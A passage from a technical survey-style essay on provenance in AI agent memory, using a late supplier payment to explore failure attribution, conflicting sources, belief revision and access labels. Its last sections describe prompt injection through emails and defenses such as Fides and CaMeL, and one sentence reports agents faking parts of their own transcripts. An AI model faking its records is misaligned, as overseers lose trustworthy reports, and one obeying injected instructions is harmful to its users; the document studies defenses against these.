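|---|---|
| None | Day 60 |
| Remove the email (s2) | Day 30 |
| Remove the note on Alice's leave (s3) | Day 60 |
| Remove the contract (s1) | Day 60 |
| Add the contract to the prompt for the payment | Day 30 |

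The email is a cause of the late payment. The note is an ancestor of the payment but not a cause. It could have caused the delay by stopping the agent from asking Alice to confirm the term, but in this test the agent still didn't write to her when the note was removed.

A change to one item has to carry through to everything derived from that item. When the agent paid, its prompt held the profile and the fact "60 days", but not the email. If the tester deleted only the email, the agent would pay on day 60 again, and the email would seem not to have caused the failure. The agent must instead write the summary and the profile again without the email, and it never extracts the fact. The items to redo are those in the email's closure. Playback doesn't work for this test because it reuses the old summary from the log.

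The last row of the table shows that missing information can cause a failure. The contract was upstream of the payment, but its text wasn't in the final prompt. A tester who only removes items would never find this. The replays don't settle whether to blame the wrong email or the missing contract, since fixing either one would have avoided the fee.

### When results vary between runs

Because a model's output can vary between runs, the company has to repeat each test and compare rates. Suppose the agent pays late in 18 of 20 runs with the note on Alice's leave and in 16 of 20 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +32, so the note may have no effect. At the same rates, with 100 runs each, the interval would barely exclude zero. Larger effects take fewer runs to detect. If the agent paid late in only 1 of 20 runs without the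 email, the company would not need more tests.

A few runs can be misleading. In experiments on self-written memory, Chen and colleagues measured how often a store filled up with false records, first with three random seeds and later with 44, and the rate changed by up to 68 percentage points. Running five models on each seed helped little, because runs that shared a seed tended to end the same way.

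*Causal Agent Replay* tests the steps of an agent's run by rerunning them many times. The tool keeps everything before a step unchanged, has the model make that step's decision again, and lets the run continue to the end. After many repetitions, it compares the rate of bad outcomes with the original result. A rerun from an early step also repeats every later decision, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter because the agent gets another chance at the later decision that mattered. The tool therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still changes the rate by more than chance.

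This method worked on a simulated three-step run with a known cause, but the paper reports no test on real failures with known causes. Having the agent decide again would miss the fault in the supplier example if the agent read the email correctly every time, because the email always gives 60 days. The tester would have to change the email's content instead, which the tool also allows.

### Two causes, either of which is enough

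Suppose a colleague had also entered "60 days" in the accounting system, after misreading an old invoice. The agent now has two wrong sources. What happens when the company removes one depends on how the agent uses them:

| Sources that give 60 days | If either is enough | If the agent needs both to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Email and accounting system | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Email only | Day 60 | Day 30 |
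| Accounting system only | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Neither | Day 30 | Day 30 |

If either source alone is enough to cause the late payment, removing one at a time doesn't prevent it, and a careless tester concludes that neither source was a cause. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. If the agent pays late only when it has both sources, removing either one prevents the late payment, so each appears fully responsible.

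Blame can be divided among sources using the Shapley value, from game theory. This is the average change in the outcome when a source is added, taken over every possible order of adding the sources. *Causal Agent Replay* uses it for failures that happen only when two steps go wrong together. In a simulated failure of this kind, the two steps got values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step got about zero.

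Each of the two wrong sources has a Shapley value of one half in both columns. If either source is enough, the first one added makes the payment late, and if the agent needs both, the second one does. The company therefore can't tell from the score whether correcting one source would fix the problem, and needs the four results in the table to find out.

Testing combinations of ancestors soon requires many runs. The original payment has six ancestors, which a tester could remove in 63 combinations. Running each combination 20 times would take 1,260 runs. The lineage graph shows that all the derived items come from three sources, so the tester can remove combinations of sources and rewrite the items derived from them. That takes only seven combinations, or 140 runs.

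### Is the restored run the same run?

A counterfactual replay's reliability depends on how accurately it restores the agent's earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should restore the state before the failure, change only that thing, and continue the run. Anyone doing this should also measure how closely an unchanged restored run matches the original.

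Their own experiment shows why. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, restored five copies of each, and had a fixed program continue from there without a language model. The copies of each state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. As in Liu and Lu's replays, the random number generator was at a different position, and restoring that position removed every difference.

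The company could fairly compare a copy that includes the email with one that doesn't, but the copied run might differ slightly from the one that incurred the fee. In the experiment, the final grade was the same in every case, so small differences may not matter for the cause. Nobody has measured whether they would change what a model does.

The label on an item can also cause a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which researchers moved a wrong claim, word for word, from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often after the move. In the supplier case, the company could test for this by leaving "60 days" in the prompt but presenting it as an unconfirmed email.

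### Naming the cause from a transcript

Most automated tools give a model the transcript of a failed run and ask it which step went wrong, without rerunning anything. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this called Who&When, which later researchers have often reused. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts labelled each run with its "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The labelling took about 84 hours, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers.

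In the main test, GPT-4o as judge named the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs when it read the whole log at once. Its best result for naming the responsible step was 14.2%, when it read one step at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* still gave 14% as the state of the art in June 2026, although models and methods had improved by then.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) now reports the highest scores, from tests of three 2026 models from Chinese developers. In its method, a model draws a graph of how later steps used earlier ones, traces suspicious steps through the graph, and then chooses the decisive error.

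| Judge and method on Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.2, whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.2, one step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The comparison between the two models is rough because the first three rows weight two parts of the benchmark equally, while the others pool all the runs. Within the GLM-5.2 rows, a better method helped far more than reading the log step by step. Long runs remain a problem, and DeFA found the right step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

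Other researchers create failures whose cause they know. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this by inserting faults into successful runs, and by having DeepSeek-R1 correct the steps of failed runs one by one until a rerun succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 could see the right answer, so a correction that revealed too much of it could have made a run succeed even if the corrected step hadn't caused the failure. The researchers trained a small model on more than 2,000 of these runs. On Who&When's generated systems, it found the right step in 42.9% of runs, against 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, when both models knew the correct answer to the task. Without the answer, it found the right step in 37.3% of runs, against 38.8% for Claude.

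*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) inserted errors into successful runs on a larger scale and kept the 9,533 that then failed. The model being tested must name the faulty agents and the type of error, and its score drops if it misses a faulty agent or wrongly names another. Training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score for naming agents from 36 to 77 out of 100. On Who&When, where the failures arose naturally, the same training raised it only from 50 to 51, probably because the model had learned to recognise inserted errors.

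Who&When Pro, a newer version of Who&When, also uses inserted errors. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of 300 text runs from it. But GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% just by reading the whole log, so these runs are much easier than the natural failures.

Two other collections from 2025 describe failures in more detail. TRAIL has 148 traces with 841 labelled errors, and according to *DoVer* (2025), its results show that even strong models struggle to debug long traces. MAST sorts failures into 14 types, such as an agent ignoring its role or skipping a check. Its creators reported that failures to verify also appear often in successful runs. So, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, a label of this type can't establish a cause without a rerun. They used two model-based coders to check 41 papers on agent failures, and each coder found at most three that restored a working state and continued the same agent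 from it.

### The right agent and the right step

Scores for naming the agent look better partly because the question is easier. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. In the supplier example, one agent did everything, so a judge would always name the right agent, but this wouldn't help the company find the cause.

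Identifying the agent that caused a failure is more useful when each agent has its own instructions or its own team of engineers. But fixing a particular mistake usually requires knowing which step went wrong. The late payment involved an extraction from an email, a summary, a profile and a decision to pay, and an error in each would need a different fix.

Judges also tend to choose steps that come after the original mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) attributes this to later steps inheriting the mistake, which can make them look worse than the step that introduced it. The extraction of "60 days" looks correct, so a judge may instead blame the payment on day 60, which looks obviously wrong.

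Even careful experts may disagree about which step was decisive, because definitions differ. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a second agent was supposed to check payment terms against contracts and didn't, the missed check would be the decisive step. Under the Who&When definition, an earlier mistake could be decisive. Both answers can be useful, but a judge that is right under one definition would be marked wrong under the other.

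### Can the agent explain itself?

Asking the agent, or reading the reasoning it wrote before acting, would take less work but would give only a declared link. If the log contains the line "The supplier allows 60 days, so payment is due today," the 60-day figure might have come from the extracted fact, from the profile, or from a habit the model learned in training.

The company could test the explanation by changing "60 days" to "45 days" in both memory items and rerunning the agent on day 45. If the agent pays that day and gives 45 days as its reason, its explanation has correctly predicted its behaviour. If it cites 45 days but waits until day 60, the term it cited did not determine when it paid.

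Written reasoning can itself be a cause, because it becomes part of the input for what the model writes next. If a tester replaces the line with "The contract allows 30 days" and the agent's next action changes, the line influenced the action. That still doesn't show that the original line was accurate about where the 60 days came from.

An agent's stated reasons are most useful as leads. An agent that writes "I won't ask Alice, because she is on leave" points to a message it never sent, which the lineage graph cannot contain. The company can then test that explanation by removing the note. It shouldn't rely on the statement alone, particularly since agents in the Hugging Face incident faked parts of their own transcripts.

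### A shorter list of suspects

A model's answer about the cause of a failure may be useful even if it is imprecise. If the model identifies roughly the right part of a long log, a person can read that part and rerun two or three steps instead of thirty. *DoVer* similarly treats the model's answer as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the run.

Some evidence suggests that models can find roughly where a run failed even when they miss the exact step. GLM-5.2, reading whole logs at once, identified the exact step in only 17.9% of Who&When runs but came within three steps in 68.5%. Coming that close is easier in short runs, and about two thirds of the runs in Who&When have at most ten steps. For the longer logs from the benchmark's one hand-built system, Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that GPT-4o came within five steps in 43.1% of runs. Some of these logs have 130 steps, so checking only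 the eleven steps around GPT-4o's guess would save a lot of reading when the guess was close enough. GPT-4o also correctly identified the agent that failed most often across all the runs of that system, which is enough to decide where to start improving it.

Automated diagnosis can also help agents improve. Deng and colleagues added DeFA to a system that writes instructions for spreadsheet tasks based on past failures. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own analysis of failures. This shows the diagnoses contained useful information, though advice can help even if it names the wrong cause.

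None of these studies timed engineers working with and without a list of suspected causes. Such a list could slow them down by leading them away from the real fault. In about 17% of DeFA's test runs with GLM-5.2, the final candidates did not include the step that caused the failure, so an engineer who checked only those candidates would not find it.

### Would better provenance improve diagnosis?

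The closest existing experiment is in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems and recorded what each agent received as well as what it wrote. They then hid parts of the record from a model that was looking for the cause:

| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the system | 56% | 19% |
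| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

When the model could also rerun parts of the system, it found the right step in 33% of cases. Logging full prompts helps, and it helps more with finding the step than with finding the agent. But the experiment varied how much text the model received, so it didn't test whether links between items help when the text stays the same.

DeFA provides limited evidence that links showing how errors spread help find the cause of a failure. When Deng and colleagues removed these links but kept the same candidate steps and their text, the share of correct steps fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. However, a model had inferred the links from the transcript, so the result doesn't show what links logged by the software would add. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance.

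A direct experiment would use failures whose causes are known from reruns, including some that began in an earlier session's memory and some with two sufficient causes. Engineers and models, randomly split into three groups, would diagnose them from the full text alone, the same text with the logged parent links, or the same text with shuffled links. The shuffled links would show whether any gain comes from correct provenance or just from having the text neatly divided. The researchers would measure the time taken, the number of reruns, and whether the proposed fix prevents the failure in new runs. If shuffled links worked as well as real ones, a company would have little reason to log links for debugging, though it might still need them for deletion.

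## Deciding between sources that disagree

In the replays of the late payment, the agent paid on day 30 when the contract was in its prompt. But that prompt also held two memory items that gave 60 days, so the agent had to choose between conflicting claims. With provenance, it can base that choice on who made each claim, when, and with what authority, and on whether claims that agree are independent.

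### Counting origins instead of copies

If the agent counts items, 60 days wins two to one, because the supplier profile (m2) and the extracted fact (m3) both give that term. But both took it from the supplier's email, so if the agent counts separate origins, the result is a tie between one email and one contract.

To count origins, the software starts from each item that states a term and follows only the support links, which lead back to the sources that support that term. Following every parent link would give the wrong count, because under the sound rule the contract is also an ancestor of the profile and would count as an origin of "60 days".

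A short calculation shows how much damage copies can do. Suppose the term must be 30 or 60 days, both are equally likely at first, contracts are right 95% of the time and supplier emails 80%. The contract then gives odds of 19 to 1 for 30 days, and the email gives odds of 4 to 1 for 60. Independent pieces of evidence multiply:

```
email counted once:         19 : 4     83% for 30 days
email counted twice:        19 : 16    54% for 30 days
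email counted three times:  19 : 64    23% for 30 days
```

The first line is correct. The second line describes an agent that treats m2 and m3 as independent. If that agent writes one more summary that repeats the figure, it will switch to 60 days without having learned anything new.

The provenance graph can only show shared origins that the system recorded. If a colleague reads the supplier's email and types "60 days" into the accounting system, the agent receives two sources with no link between them and again counts them as independent.

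### Four rules and their failures

Suppose the parties signed the contract on 10 January, the supplier sent the email on 1 March, and the agent read both on 3 March, the email first. The common rules give different answers:

| Rule | Choice | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Latest wins | 60 days by date of writing, 30 days by order of reading | A new mistake replaces an old truth |
| Highest authority wins | 30 days | The authority may be wrong or out of date |
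| Most independent origins win | A tie | Several weak sources can outvote a good one |
| Keep both and report the conflict | None until somebody decides | Decisions take time, and people start to ignore frequent reports |

The authority rule works here because a contract can set a payment term and an ordinary email usually can't change it. Ding and colleagues treat authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action, as separate from provenance. The email's provenance is clear, since everyone knows who sent it and when, but it has no authority over the term.

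When sources give different numbers, a model can also choose a value between them. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), an experiment on conflicting estimates, measures reliance on a source with an index that is 0 when the model's answer matches the average of the other sources and 1 when it matches the source under study. An agent that paid on day 45 would score 0.5 for reliance on the contract. A compromise can be sensible for a sales forecast, but not for this payment term, because no source supports 45 days.

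### When a fact held and when the system learned it

"Latest" is ambiguous because a fact has two kinds of date. Database researchers distinguish valid time, when a fact is true in the world, from transaction time, when the database records it. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) notes that SQL has supported both since 2011, though few applications use them.

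Suppose the parties really do change the term to 45 days from 1 May, but the agent reads the amendment only on 20 May. A record with both kinds of time would look like this:

| Term | Held from | Held until | Recorded | Retired from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 January | 1 May | 3 March | 20 May |
| 45 days | 1 May | – | 20 May | – |

If the agent applied 30 days to an invoice on 10 May, the "held" columns show that it used the wrong term, and the other two columns show that the correct term was not yet available to it. With only one kind of date, an auditor could establish only one of these facts.

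*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory service that stores all four dates. When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related facts in the store. If the model finds that the new fact contradicts an old one and their periods overlap, the software sets the old fact's end date to the new one's start date and keeps the old fact as history. A later post by the company (Zep, 2026) says the record also shows which source ended the old fact.

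This works well for the amendment but badly for a mistaken email. Rasmussen and colleagues write that their software consistently prioritizes new information. If the agent had stored the contract first and the email second, the software would probably have recorded that the term changed from 30 to 60 days on 1 March, a change that never happened.

Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, warn against handling every conflict with a newest-wins rule. They distinguish three cases, which need different entries in the record:

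- In a supersession, such as the amendment, the old fact was true until the new one replaced it, so it gets an end date.
- In a correction, the stored fact was never true. The record should show when the system believed "60 days", but give it no period in which it held.
- In a coexistence, both facts are true in different contexts, such as 30 days for spare parts and 60 for custom tools. Both stay, each with its scope.

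Provenance helps to tell these cases apart, because a signed amendment suggests a supersession and an informal email doesn't.

*ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a memory system that partly preserves this distinction by using separate link types for contradiction and supersession. It can therefore store a conflict without deciding which claim is correct. But when one fact supersedes another, the system marks the old one as valid until the new one arrived. In the amendment example, it would show the 30-day term as valid until 20 May, so the mistake on 10 May would look correct.

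### Versions and belief revision

Logicians were studying how to revise beliefs long before AI agents had memories. The best-known theory, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, and consists of conditions that any rational revision should meet. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* summarises these conditions. The revised beliefs must include the new one. If the new belief is consistent with the old ones, all the old ones should be kept, and nothing should be added except what follows from the combination.

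*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies this theory to Kumiho, a memory system that Park built. To change a belief, Kumiho adds a revision, links it to the old version as its replacement, and moves the tag that marks the current version. It never edits the stored belief. In Park's example, "client now prefers cool tones" replaces "client prefers warm tones". The old preference stays in the store, but a search returns it only on request.

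If the supplier's term were stored this way, the contract would produce revision 1, "30 days", and the email would produce revision 2, "60 days". When somebody noticed the mistake, the company could add a third revision based on the contract, and the history would show all three. The original AGM conditions don't cover how a revision should depend on earlier ones. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief change, distinguishes methods that keep no history, part of it or all of it. A partial history is not enough to undo a change.

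Park proves that Kumiho meets AGM's basic conditions, leaves two further ones open, and reports that the software passed all 49 test scenarios. These results concern what happens after a system accepts a claim. Under AGM, new information always overrides conflicting beliefs, so a system that replaced "30 days" with "60 days" because of the email would also meet the conditions. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference*, a paper on the logic behind the theory, acknowledges that this policy is not right in every situation and explains that AGM assumes the agent has a good reason to prefer the new claim. A system therefore needs some other rule to choose between the contract and the email.

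The headline scores of memory systems don't show how well they choose between conflicting sources, because the tests mix changed facts with facts that stayed the same, or measure something else. Rasmussen and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 18.5% on LongMemEval, but that figure is not specific to updated facts. Park reports that Kumiho scored 93.3% on LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether an agent recalls constraints that a question only hints at. The benchmark's creators got results in the mid-80s when they ran Kumiho themselves.

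Some newer work tests how systems handle outdated memories. According to *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), the Memora benchmark penalises answers that rely on obsolete memories, and another benchmark, STALE, tests implicit conflicts between stored and new information. A third project, A-TMA, gives separate scores for failures in maintaining memories, retrieving them and answering. Separate scores would help the company, since an agent can store the right term and still pay late because the search returned the wrong one.

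### Do language models follow the better source?

If the software passes both claims to the model, the model chooses between them by its own rule. Xie and others found in 2024 that models tend to follow the majority. Later experiments vary the source of a claim and measure whether the model's choice changes with it.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or product. They first measured how likely a model was to choose each version when neither had a source, then measured how that likelihood changed when they attributed the versions to invented sources. Most models preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

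Repetition reversed this ranking. When two social media users each had a table with the same claim, all 13 models preferred that claim to the government's version, and the preference shifted by an average of 34 percentage points. The shift was only 6 points when the researchers named both users above a single table, but 30 points when they printed one user's table twice. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text, not to the number of people who agreed. An agent's prompt contains similar repetition when it includes both the supplier profile and the extracted fact.

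Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates before they reach the model would work in this test, but it's harder in real collections, where copies have different wording. Support links would help because they identify copies by origin.

The models in that study were older and had to answer without first reasoning in writing. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models, including some newer ones, on 500 fictional scenarios. In one test, two sources disagreed, one of which had been right in 7 of its last 8 reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, separately, which claim it would choose. Then they swapped the two records and measured how much its choice changed.

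The table gives results for five models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last three columns show how much the models' choices changed, in percentage points, when the researchers swapped the track records, made one event happen later, or replaced two messengers carrying the same evidence with two carrying separate evidence.

| Model | Names the better source | Track records swapped | Later event | Separate evidence |
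|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

All five models could name the better source almost every time, but this never affected Qwen3.8-27B's choice. Zhang and colleagues assign no correct answer to these conflicts and warn that a larger effect isn't necessarily better. Still, when there are only two possible answers, a source that is right half the time is no better than chance, so ignoring the other source's record is hard to defend.

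Plain repetition had less effect here than in the earlier study. It moved choices by no more than 7 points in most models, but by 17 in Claude Opus 4.7. The two studies presented their evidence differently, so the newer models may not fully explain the smaller effect. Some models also responded to the order of the text. Qwen3.5-27B favoured the last claim by 44 points.

A company that replaces its model can therefore change which source the agent relies on without changing anything in the agent's memory. To test whether they could control this, Zhang and colleagues added material to the prompts of three Qwen models. Restating the facts about each source raised the effect of swapping track records from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Arranging the same facts as a ledger made no clear difference. Adding a written rule for weighing the evidence raised the effect to 64 points. The smallest model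 still did not use track records, though the rule made it more sensitive to whether the evidence was independent.

So provenance in the prompt may have little effect unless the prompt also explains how to use it, and a general instruction may not be enough. One prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026), a study of conflicting evidence, asks the model to consider the "quality, recency, and credibility" of sources. In the supplier example, the email is more recent but the contract is more credible, and the instruction doesn't rank those two criteria.

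### When the authority is wrong

Knowing where a claim came from doesn't make it true, so a written rule that always favors one kind of source can also preserve an error by discounting the evidence against it. For example, the contract in the agent's store might be out of date because nobody filed an amendment, and the supplier's email would then be right. A company that always ranks contracts above emails would pay early each time and dismiss every message pointing out the mistake.

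Schuster and colleagues agree that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They note that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people with little power are sometimes more credible than the official account. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would wrongly favor *Pravda* in this case.

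But models would still rank sources without provenance. The models in both experiments already favoured some sources or some positions in the text, and nobody at the company chose those preferences. With a written rule that refers to recorded sources, a colleague can at least see why the system used the contract and change the rule.

The rule can also vary with the decision. Zep gives the example of a medical fact with three sources, two of them verified. A penicillin allergy should block a prescription even if only one source is verified, or none, because missing a real allergy is the worse mistake. A patient's recorded consent to a procedure should count only if every source is verified. Zep's software offers both tests and leaves the choice to the application. Similarly, the company could stop a payment on any fraud warning but accept a supplier's new bank account number only from verified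 sources.

Provenance also lets the company revise the ranking from experience. If it records the source of each claim, it can count how often contracts, emails and accounting entries turned out to be right. The counts will be skewed if people check only rejected claims, because errors in the top-ranked source will go unnoticed. Checking a random sample of the conflicts in which the contract's claim was accepted would reduce this bias.

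For a single payment, checking the date is often better than ranking the sources. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the conflict, the five models in the table chose correctly in at least 96% of cases, even though they had weighed the conflicting evidence differently. The company could have the agent hold any payment whose date depends on an unresolved conflict and ask the finance team before day 30. Asking takes a few minutes, so it makes sense when a wrong date would mean a late fee, but not for every disagreement in the agent's memory.

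## Applying a source's access restrictions to what is derived from it

Most of the company's staff are not allowed to open the contract. The document archive enforces this restriction by checking who is requesting a file before opening it. The agent passed this check when it read the contract, but it then wrote the day summary (m1) to its own memory, which the archive does not control. If the summary mentions the payment term, anyone who can search the agent's memory can learn the term without opening the contract.

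Ding and colleagues list "scope non-expansion" among the properties that stored state should keep, meaning that the group of people who may use an item shouldn't grow as the agent processes it. Software can enforce this if it has a record of which items each item was derived from.

### Combining the parents' labels

Under the usual rule, which comes from Denning's 1976 lattice model of secure information flow, each item carries a label, and a derived item's label combines the restrictions of all its parents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to AI agents. If each label is a list of permitted readers, the derived item's label keeps only the readers who appear on every parent's list. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

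A similar label records trustworthiness by listing everyone who could have written the content. A derived item's list is the union of its parents' lists, because anyone who could write to a parent could have affected the result. In the simplest version, an item is either trusted or untrusted, and one untrusted parent makes the derived item untrusted.

Suppose the company trusts its contracts and its own staff's notes, but not emails from outside:

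| Item | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| s1, contract | Finance | Yes |
| s2, supplier's email | All staff | No |
| s3, note on Alice's leave | All staff | Yes |
| m1, day summary | Finance | No |
| m2, supplier profile | Finance | No |
| m3, "60 days" | All staff | No |

The summary and the profile inherit the more restrictive part of each source's label. The contract limits their readers to finance staff, and the email means that nobody should act on them without checking them first.

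### When the filter hides the contradiction

A salesperson now asks the agent for the supplier's payment terms. The software searches the memory with the salesperson's permissions, which exclude the contract, the summary and the profile. It finds the email and the extracted fact, and the agent answers "60 days". The access rule has worked as intended, but the salesperson has the wrong figure and no sign that anything contradicts it. The rules for choosing between sources can't help, because the agent receives only one claim.

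Letting the agent read everything and filtering only its answer doesn't solve the problem, because the contract would then be one of the answer's sources and the salesperson could not read the answer either.

A better option is a warning that this figure conflicts with a source the reader can't open. The warning reveals that a conflict exists, but not what the contract states. It should appear only beside stored claims, because a reader who could test their own guesses would soon find the term, just as they could by guessing at a hashed one. A stricter company could withhold the extracted fact from everybody until finance has resolved the conflict, but the salesperson would then have no answer.

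Zep, a commercial memory service, can filter facts by the tags on their sources. An operator tags a source once, for instance with its department or classification, and the software can read that tag on every fact derived from the source. Access policies use the tags to determine which facts a given access key may retrieve. When a fact has several sources, the operator chooses whether all of them must satisfy the policy or only one.

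That choice would determine what the salesperson sees. Zep links a fact to the sources that support it and to any later source that invalidated it. If the software had recorded that the contract invalidated "60 days", a policy requiring every parent to be open would probably hide the wrong figure too, while a policy requiring only one open parent would show it. The second policy protects confidential material only if the open parent contains everything in the fact. Zep's post gives no measurements of how well the filters work.

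### Stopping actions that rest on untrusted items

The trust label matters most when an agent acts. Text in an email or on a web page can contain instructions meant to redirect the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. Models sometimes follow such instructions, and a filter that usually recognises them gives no guarantee. Costa and colleagues instead check labels before each tool call, using two policies:

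- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted.
- A message may go out only if everyone who will receive it may read everything in it.

The second policy doesn't prevent an agent from being misled, but it limits the damage if that happens. Neither policy covers what people can infer from the agent's behaviour. Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee about direct flows of data, and accept that an observer may learn something from the agent's choice of actions. A salesperson who sees in the accounts that the agent paid on day 30 can guess what the contract states.

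*Conflux* (2026) applies the same idea to named people. Each time the agent reads an item, the software adds the item's authors to a list of people whose authority the next action depends on. After reading the email, the agent could pay only if the supplier's authority also covered the payment, which it presumably wouldn't. The paper proves that no safe rule based on the same list can permit more actions than the paper's rule does. To permit more actions safely, a system needs a more precise record of what went into each one.

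In the supplier example, the payment depended on the profile and the extracted fact, both untrusted, so a label check would have stopped it and referred it to finance. But the check would have run only when the agent tried to pay on day 60, and the payment was late after day 30. Waiting involves no tool call, so it would not have triggered the check. To prevent the fee, the company would also have to treat setting a payment date as a sensitive action.

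### Four systems and their tests

The simplest way to carry labels is to give the whole conversation one label and tighten it whenever the agent reads something more restricted. After the agent reads one outside email, everything it does next is labelled untrusted. Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids some of this tightening by hiding text from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns an untrusted email, the software stores the text and shows the planning model only a name for it, such as "email 1". The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the email.

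If the email has to be read, a second model without any tools reads it. Its answer also stays hidden from the planning model unless that model requests it. Fides can limit the answer to yes or no, which is only one bit and leaves little room for instructions. A company could then treat a yes or no from an untrusted email as safe enough to act on, but not free text.

The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and a set of injection attacks on them. With GPT-4o and no label checks, an ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks and Fides for 21. With checks, both fell for none, after the researchers had inspected the runs and discounted a few that the benchmark had counted as successes. The checks therefore provided the security, while the hiding mainly let the agent finish more work under them:

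| Tasks completed, no attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| Fides, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Fides did worse on travel because GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden items. Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger model at the time. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it.

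The test favours the checks in two ways. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to decide what to distrust before any attack happens. They also left out the enforced yes-or-no answers, so the test doesn't show how safe those are.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, also separates a model that plans from a model that reads untrusted text. It works out the expected steps from the user's request and then holds the agent to them. Sequeira and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, ran CaMeL on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks. It blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of legitimate tasks and took about 27 seconds per run. The comparison is rough because Sequeira and colleagues built a competing system, which they tested on recorded runs, and they could not test CaMeL that way.

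Agent-Sentry tracks where each argument of a tool call came from and compares the pattern with earlier runs. The same email address can be a proper recipient if the user typed it but a suspicious one if it came from a retrieved message, and a list of approved addresses doesn't distinguish these cases. If the pattern is unclear, the software checks the argument's value against those in earlier legitimate runs, and a language model judges the cases that are still unclear.

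On the two benchmarks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs, but the researchers built the rules from the same runs they tested them on. On runs not used to build the rules, it blocked 93.2% and allowed 87.1%. When they built the rules only from their own larger collection of runs, it blocked 95.0% but allowed 79.1%, so a company should expect more false alarms on unfamiliar work. Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report where each argument came from. It checks some of these reports, for instance by looking for the value in the text of the claimed source, but the researchers acknowledge that it still depends on the agent's reporting.

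Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that Fides discards its labels when a run ends. If the agent summarises an untrusted email on Monday and reads the summary in a new run on Friday, the summary is no longer marked as untrusted. MemLineage stores each memory item with its label and a record of the items it was derived from. It signs all of this so that nobody without the key can change the label unnoticed. A signature alone would not be enough, because it would confirm only that the agent wrote the summary.

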